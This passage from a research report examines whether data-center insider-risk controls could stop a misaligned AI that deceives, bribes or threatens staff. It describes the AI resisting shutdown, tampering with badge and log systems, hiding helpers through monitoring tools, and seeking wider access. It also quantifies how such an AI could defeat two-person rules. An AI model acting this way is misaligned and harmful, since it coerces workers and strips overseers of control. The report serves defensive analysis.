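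At Abilene's average wage of $57,600, the escorts would cost about $0.6 million to $2.4 million a year, no more than that campus might earn in a few hours. Finding them would be harder than paying them, since operators already struggle to fill ordinary jobs. An escort would need clearance designed for people who look after model weights, and enough understanding of the repair to notice something odd.

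Clearing dozens of technicians to replace parts without an escort would conflict with another common rule. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends giving people only the minimum access they need, but the site would be giving its highest clearance to people who have no reason to handle model weights.

The effect on repair speed depends mostly on how many spare escorts there are. The table assumes that vendors arrive exactly when an escort is free, but breakdowns are less convenient. If crews arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives their average wait:

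average wait = *P* × *T* / (*c* − *a*)

Here *P* is the chance that every escort is busy, *T* is the length of a visit, *c* is the number of escorts and *a* is the average number of crews that need one. If five crews need an escort on average and there are only five escorts, the queue keeps growing. With six escorts the average wait is about 2 hours 20 minutes, with seven it is 40 minutes and with eight it is 13 minutes. The formula assumes that work continues at this rate indefinitely, so it overstates the wait in a single shift. Scheduling routine visits would also shorten the wait.

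Even a long wait to repair broken accelerators would take little of a site's capacity out of use. At Meta's failure rates, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have up to 25 GPU faults a day. If each repair took a day longer and kept an eight-chip server out of use, about 200 more chips (0.2% of the site) would be idle at any time. If each fault idled a whole 72-chip rack, the loss would be 1.8%.

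A coolant leak in a hall is different, because a 40-minute wait could mean shutting the hall down. The two-person rule would also reduce the number of places a small night team could work at once. A team of three, like the one at Microsoft's Sydney site in 2023, could work in only one place instead of three. A team of seven could form three pairs. Chillers like those that failed in Sydney might be outside a Red Zone, so the rule might not slow their repair.

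A site could reduce these delays by keeping cleared engineers from the main equipment makers on its permanent staff, or by letting more repairs wait until the next scheduled visit. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) finds that companies could already use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running trained models. But it lists restricted physical access among the constraints on their general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

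### What companies do now

Current practice is much looser and harder to observe. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared common security standards with the needs of sites that train advanced models. It found that the standards were not designed for AI training. AI companies and operators therefore either treat these sites like ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls, with no consistent way to prove that the controls work.

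The gaps it highlights are mostly technical, such as traffic between accelerators, the software that manages servers, and saved copies of a model, and don't include staff vetting. This could mean existing rules on staff work well enough at AI sites, since the think tank says many existing controls still apply. But it considered only sites with a single owner and a single user, so it didn't have to address a chain of employers like the one at Abilene.

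NIST has not yet covered these workers. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, building, power, cooling and personnel to a related project. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) included a group session on facilities, including physical and personnel security, and talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3. Wiley Rein expects the NIST draft to influence federal contracts once it is final, as earlier NIST publications did, so the related project could eventually affect guards and technicians through those contracts too.

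One group of experts rated vetting a modest priority for AI security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked specialists from industry, government and civil society to score possible projects. Government-supported background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The chapter on these checks covers "sensitive AI lab personnel", which may not include a guard or electrician who works for another employer. Only 14 people took part in the workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each project would be.

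Operators say they are tightening their rules. Kleyman (2026), in *The New Front Line*, reports a survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, in which 61% of respondents ranked human threats among their top concerns and 58% ranked ransomware. Human threats topped the list for the first time in ten years. In the past one to two years, 84% had changed their physical security requirements, and stronger vetting of vendors and contractors was among the most common changes. Kleyman does not report how many strengthened their vetting or what the new checks involve.

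One contractor, Salute, supplies security staff from construction through daily operation and provides services of some kind to 80% of data center operators worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. If that figure is right, the hiring standards of a few contractors may matter more than any one AI company's policy.

Large cloud companies publish general descriptions of their controls. Microsoft says the guards at its Azure data centers have passed background checks, and that it approves each person's access for a particular area and a limited time. Amazon's cloud business describes similar limits, with escorts for visitors. These descriptions cover much of the sequence that NIST and NPSA recommend, but they omit what the guards' checks involve and how often contractors fail them.

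AI companies that rent their computing power seem to publish even less about the people in those buildings. Their safety policies deal mainly with their own staff and the theft of model weights. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that its security standard had to stop.

Regulation may make more of this information available, though mostly to officials. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by the models. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI companies report how they vet people, how many have each level of access and how often somebody breaks the security rules. They say this goes beyond what companies do now, and that companies should send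 the details to regulators confidentially because a published list of safeguards could help a malicious insider get around them.

NPSA's *People risks for users* (2023) advises data center clients, such as AI companies that rent their buildings, to seek assurance that the operator screens anyone who may gain access to their critical assets. At a site like Abilene, OpenAI's question about a night guard might have to go through Oracle and then Crusoe to reach a security firm that has no contract with OpenAI.

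## Would those controls work against an AI that uses staff?

The usual insider-risk controls would probably work best against bribery and worst against deception. Most are designed to find people who have a reason to do harm, and a technician who follows a false work order has no such reason. Nobody seems to have tested these controls against an AI that tries to use staff. The nearest evidence is from cases where human insiders got past them, mostly at banks and nuclear plants.

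### How each control handles each route

The ratings in this table are judgments about how each control works:

| Control | Deception | Payment | Recruitment through sympathy | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Weak: there is no motive to find | Fair: debts or past fraud may show up | Weak: sympathy may develop after hiring | Weak: almost everyone has somebody to protect |
| Watching for odd behavior | Weak: the worker behaves normally | Fair: a worker may seem nervous or suddenly richer | Fair, if coworkers report what they hear | Fair: fear may show |
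| Badges and access limits | Weak: the job is within the worker's usual access | Fair: each bribe buys less | Fair: each helper can do less | Fair: each victim can do less |
| Two-person rule | Weak if both read the same false order | Strong if the AI must bribe both separately | Strong unless the two are friends | Strong unless the AI threatens both |
| Confidential reporting line | Weak until somebody has doubts | Strong if workers trust it | Fair: only a colleague would report | Fair: the worker may fear exposure |

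Bunn and Sagan (2014) argue in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that vetting cannot solve the problem, because checks often miss warning signs and an honest employee may change later or act under duress. For example, Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 after working there for many years. Vetting is more useful against bribes, because it can identify people whose debts would make one hard to refuse. But it would also exclude many honest people who are in debt.

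Hiring more guards adds insiders as well as protection. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Guards may have made up much of the staff or had the best opportunities to steal, so this figure doesn't show that they are less honest than other workers.

Watching for odd behavior can work if somebody acts on the signs. According to Bunn and Sagan, 97% of the insiders in a study of computer system sabotage had already worried supervisors or coworkers, but their organizations ignored the signs.

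Access limits reduce what an AI can get from any one worker. But they do little to stop a worker from failing to act, because an electrician who is allowed to open a breaker can also leave it closed.

### The two-person rule

Suppose a sensitive act requires two people, and each has a 10% chance of accepting a bribe. If they decide independently, there is a 1% chance that both accept, so requiring a second person makes bribery ten times less likely to succeed.

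People who work together often don't decide independently. If each would go along with probability *p*, but the second person simply follows the first in a share *c* of cases, the chance that both go along is:

*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*]

Here are the results for the bribe and for a false order that would fool 30% of people working alone (both probabilities are invented):

| How often the second person follows the first | Both accept the bribe | Both believe the false order |
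|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 9% |
| Half the time | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| Always | 10% | 30% |

A false work order would probably be near the bottom of the table, because both people read the same text and see the same equipment. The second person helps much more if they get their information separately, for example by phoning the client while the first person inspects the machine.

Even the 1% for bribery assumes that the AI has to bribe one particular pair. If it could approach anyone on a large staff, and 10% would accept while 30% would report it, it would have a 25% chance of recruiting one person before anybody reported it, as in the earlier model, and about a 6% chance (0.25²) of recruiting two. It would then have to get both onto the same shift, which would be easier if it also managed the schedule.

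Threats can also defeat a two-person rule. The vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together, so the gang that robbed it coerced both. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which about 10% of insider crimes involved more than one insider. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

A two-person rule can help an AI prevent a shutdown, because the AI has to corrupt only one of the two people needed to cut the power. With the same 0.1 probability for each, at least one would accept 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. Operators worried about misaligned AI would therefore do better to let one authorized person stop the machines and require two to restart them, though this would make it easier for one person to cause an outage.

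### Controls that run on software

Software runs the badge readers, shift schedules, work orders and access logs. A misaligned AI that could change these systems might give a helper access to another room or delete the record of a visit. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping such systems separate from its AI models, but that becomes harder as companies use AI to run them.

Security teams are also adopting AI to monitor staff. INSA, an association of US intelligence and security organizations, contrasts these tools with older methods that relied on fixed rules and people reading logs. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, recommend that security staff explore such tools, which could help with vetting and detect unusual behavior. The tools could well catch more bribed workers than a tired supervisor would. But a misaligned AI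 that monitored staff could ignore those who were helping it and raise suspicion about those who refused its orders.

Robert Hanssen, who sold FBI secrets to Moscow, had a similar advantage because he worked in the part of the bureau that hunted spies. According to Bunn and Sagan, he searched its database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him.

An AI might not have to break into these systems. Martin and Mercer suggest that it could persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming that it needs this to do its job. They also suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work, to guard against AI systems drifting from their goals. This would help if the models failed independently, but the calculation for two people also applies here, because two models given the same false log may both be misled by it.

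### An AI insider, and the people an AI uses

Writers on this subject use "insider" for two different things. An AI can itself be an insider when a company has given it access to files, networks and people. An AI can also turn a person into an insider threat by deceiving, paying or threatening them. Most of the literature is about the AI as insider, and the recommendations apply to on-site workers only indirectly.

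*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI safety organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, deals mainly with AI in the US government. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now have access to classified networks and to staff with security clearances, and that models have tried sabotage and blackmail in tests. Most existing insider-risk programs refer to "a person", so they may not cover a model. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in conditions like those of their real jobs, monitoring them continuously, and limiting the damage they can do if those measures fail.

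These measures could protect technicians even though they apply to the model. A monitor that read the AI's outgoing messages might catch an offer of money before any worker saw it. But the memo treats blackmail mainly as a possible information leak. At a data center, a blackmailed electrician would be a second insider, whose actions might not appear in any record of what the model did. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that models may behave differently in real use than in the tests.

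A US government definition of insider risk covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it would include a deceived technician. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which Bunn and Sagan criticize, requires malice, and the British guidance for data centers is similarly narrow. A company that adopts a narrow definition may never ask how an honest employee could do harm.

Martin and Mercer's article, in the journal of the British defense think tank RUSI, comes closer to covering both meanings. Martin once headed the agency that became NPSA. He and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they replace "person" with "entity" to include AI. They classify insiders by, among other things, whether they act knowingly and whether somebody else directs them. Under this scheme, a technician acting on a false work order is unwitting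 and directed, while a bribed technician acts knowingly.

Martin and Mercer note that most AI systems can affect the physical world only through something else, such as the software that controls infrastructure. An AI could also act through on-site workers, though the article doesn't discuss them. Martin and Mercer mention confidential channels for reporting a colleague who behaves oddly, and suggest similar measures for AI. In a data center, this would let a technician report a strange series of work orders as easily as a strange coworker. They also warn that there is little evidence on how well many existing personnel controls work, even against humans.

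In the talk *Security*, Thiergart describes AI systems as a new type of insider threat and warns that a misaligned one might try to take control of a data center. She thinks no containment could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but strong containment could give people time to find better solutions. On-site staff are part of that containment, so they would need a way to use the time, such as authority to cut the power. She also considers US security clearances too slow for the AI industry and says strict limits on sharing information would reduce productivity too much. Slow clearances would be even less practical for contractors, since many start at short notice.

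### What strict controls missed at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have some of the strictest civilian controls. In the US, eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* covers employees and contractors who enter protected areas without an escort. The plant must check their job history, credit history, reputation and criminal record. They also take a psychological test, and those in critical jobs have an interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist. Once they have access, they must report their own arrests and any worrying behavior by others, and about once a year they take refresher training on what to look for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires each plant to keep checking whether people with access are still trustworthy, and to have several layers of defense against insiders.

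The rule also covers "any individual" who could affect a plant's safety or security electronically, including remotely. A data center rule with the same scope would cover a remote coordinator who writes work orders, whom most physical security rules would not cover. To cover an AI in that role, it would have to mention AI explicitly, because a model probably isn't an individual and has no credit history to check.

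Such rules still depend on people speaking up. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and had unescorted access outside the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned some of them about a holy war, but none of his fellow union members seem to have reported it, although the rules required them to. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan don't suggest that he harmed any of the plants.

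The 1982 bombing of South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant shows what can happen when a site does not apply its controls to a contractor. Rodney Wilkinson, a draftsman for one of the builders, planted four mines there for the African National Congress, then a banned liberation movement. *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015) reports that nobody had checked his background, which included opposition to nuclear power and desertion from the army. A check limited to criminal convictions might have missed the desertion, because the army never prosecuted him.

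Guards had a chance to stop Wilkinson earlier. Mail & Guardian's *Hiccups in the holy of holies* (1995) reports that he once smuggled in a bottle of vodka, partly to test security, and was caught with it in the main control room. A security officer who knew him from a squash club let him off with a warning. Knowing the staff can help a guard spot an impostor, but it can also make the guard too lenient with a real employee.

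The bombing delayed the plant by 18 months and caused up to 500 million rand in damage. The minister responsible said watertight security was very difficult with about 5,000 people on a construction site. The Abilene campus has had more construction workers than that while some of its buildings were already running AI.

In 2014, an insider at Belgium's Doel 4 nuclear plant drained 65,000 liters of turbine oil by opening by hand a valve meant to empty the oil quickly in a fire. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that there was no camera near the valve and that the badge system was poor. Investigators concluded that the culprit was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, but they closed the case after seven years without charging anyone. Repairs cost more than €100 million, according to The Brussels Times'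 *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*.

The regulator then introduced a two-person rule for certain areas of every Belgian nuclear plant and required more cameras and changes to the badge systems, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. The operator, Electrabel, also locked major installations and closed some areas to staff, according to its statement *Doel 4*.

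Doel is a useful warning for AI sites because the damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the SL5 draft may leave power and cooling equipment outside its most protected zones. A US nuclear plant had trouble with such equipment in 2012, when coolant turned up in the oil of a backup diesel generator at San Onofre in California. The company found "evidence of potential tampering".

The saboteurs at Koeberg and Doel wanted to cause damage or stop a plant, whereas a misaligned AI would usually want the machines to keep running. Nuclear-plant controls against sabotage aim to prevent unauthorized acts, so in a data center they would do more to stop a technician from making an unauthorized change than to deal with one who ignored a shutdown order.

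### Checks that an AI could not rewrite

Some checks do not depend on software that an AI on site could reach. The costs below are rough guesses for a site with eight data halls:

| Remedy | What it could catch | Main weakness | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back a known person | An order from an impostor | The AI may control the phone system | A few minutes for each unusual order |
| Reading meters by hand | A hall that is running when the screen says it is off | Meters do not show what a server is computing | About one full-time worker |
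| Manual power controls | Software that ignores a shutdown order | Accidents and sabotage | New equipment, and the cost of any mistaken shutdown |
| A reporting line outside the company | Bribes, threats and managers who ignore a warning | Somebody outside must have the power to act | A small staff that answers at all hours |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Somebody opening or altering a machine | They do nothing if nobody touches the machine | Unknown, and repairs become harder |

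Call-backs are probably the most worthwhile control, because they counter the route the other controls handle worst. Staff would need a printed list of people who may order a shutdown or unusual work, and a phone that doesn't use the company's network. It would help if the people on the list had visited the site, so that a technician could ask about something only the two of them knew. With high turnover, however, somebody would have to update the list constantly. A call-back also fails if the manager who answers has believed the same false report.

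Suppose a technician spends 15 minutes per shift reading the meters in each of the eight halls. That takes two hours a shift, or 42 hours a week over 21 shifts. The rounds would be useful mainly after an order to stop a whole hall. They would also give staff a regular reason to walk through the building. Regular rounds helped Frank Wills notice the tape at the Watergate complex.

Manual power controls are the most direct remedy and the easiest to misuse. At the Doel nuclear plant, somebody committed sabotage by opening a safety valve that anyone nearby could reach and open. An AI could also trick a worker into cutting power to the machines that monitor it. A site could lock the controls and give keys to a few people on each shift, but the AI might then try to bribe the key holders first.

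A reporting line outside the company would help a worker whose manager wanted the machines to stay on. Legal protection for workers who use one is uneven, and no authority seems to run such a line for data centers. An AI might also send floods of false reports to a line that accepted written messages, so a line that people could call or visit would be safer. At US nuclear plants, the official who receives a report must reassess the reported person's access. To act on reports about a data center, someone outside it would need similar authority over the equipment.

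Tamper-evident enclosures show whether somebody has opened a machine. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose using them to verify how AI companies use their chips, and also describe enclosures that disable a chip when somebody breaks in. Seals alone are weak evidence. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which testers defeated all 120 common types of seal they tried, in about five minutes on average. Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing, but that states could probably defeat even the best enclosures.

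Enclosures also make repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne would prefer not to open one after sealing it, and suggest including spare chips. If chips failed at the Llama 3 rate of about 9% a year and every fault were permanent, a rack that nobody opened for four years would lose about 31% of its chips (1 − 0.91⁴). Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would normally accept an added cost of only 1–2%, or 5% if regulators required it and 20% with strong support from leaders. Spares for four years could cost more than even the 20% limit.

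Petrie and Aarne describe another idea that may suit this problem better. New firmware could make accelerators stop unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed their permission to run. The AI would then need someone's approval to keep running, so a technician who did nothing would no longer be helping it. But this would need the chipmakers' cooperation, and a sophisticated attacker with physical access might defeat it. An official could also be tricked into renewing the permission, and a mistake could shut down legitimate services.

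### The cost to workers

Nuclear-style vetting would be intrusive for a guard who earns about $40,000 a year and never sees a model's weights. The employer would get the guard's credit history, psychological test results and personal references, and would then monitor the guard at work for years. Suspicion can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Electrabel says the Doel sabotage had psychological and social consequences for its employees.

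Resentment could weaken the controls. In the study of computer sabotage by insiders, 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion. Bunn and Sagan also say that disgruntled employees are less likely to report suspicious behavior, and several of the defenses above depend on such reports. An operator that treats its contractors as suspects might therefore lose their help, though nobody has measured whether strict monitoring creates more insiders than it catches.

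Bunn and Sagan argue that reducing resentment is neither difficult nor expensive. They recommend complaint procedures that get results, praise for good work and action against bullying bosses. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* also emphasizes human factors over purely technological defenses. A site with many employers would have to decide who was responsible for these measures, because a guard's complaint about a client's manager may go to a security firm that does not want to upset the client.

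Rules that slow people down also tempt them to cheat. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute with two radiation detectors at the exit from a vault. Staff switched off the more sensitive one every Thursday because work next door kept setting it off, and every insider knew they did this. Data-center staff could likewise bypass an escort rule that kept a technician waiting 40 minutes with a leaking pipe.

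Vetting creates its own risk, because a database of debts, arrests and psychological problems would be very useful to an AI trying to bribe or blackmail staff. An operator could reduce this risk by collecting less and keeping the most sensitive files on paper, but paper is slower to search and does not suit the AI tools that security teams are adopting.

Even nuclear plants face pressure to spend less on these controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to reduce random drug testing for most plant employees and to let sites escort construction workers instead of enrolling them in a fitness-for-duty program. These and many other changes would together save $45–52 million a year, or about half a million dollars per US reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that the commission's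 staff also want to replace eight security inspection procedures, including those for access control and fitness for duty, with two broader ones.

The commission says that nuclear plants would remain adequately secure under its proposed rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) disagrees, saying the rules would let owners "dramatically weaken" the plants' protection against terrorists. The commission had to publish its proposal and invite objections, whereas the operator of a private data center could usually drop a voluntary control without telling anyone outside the company.
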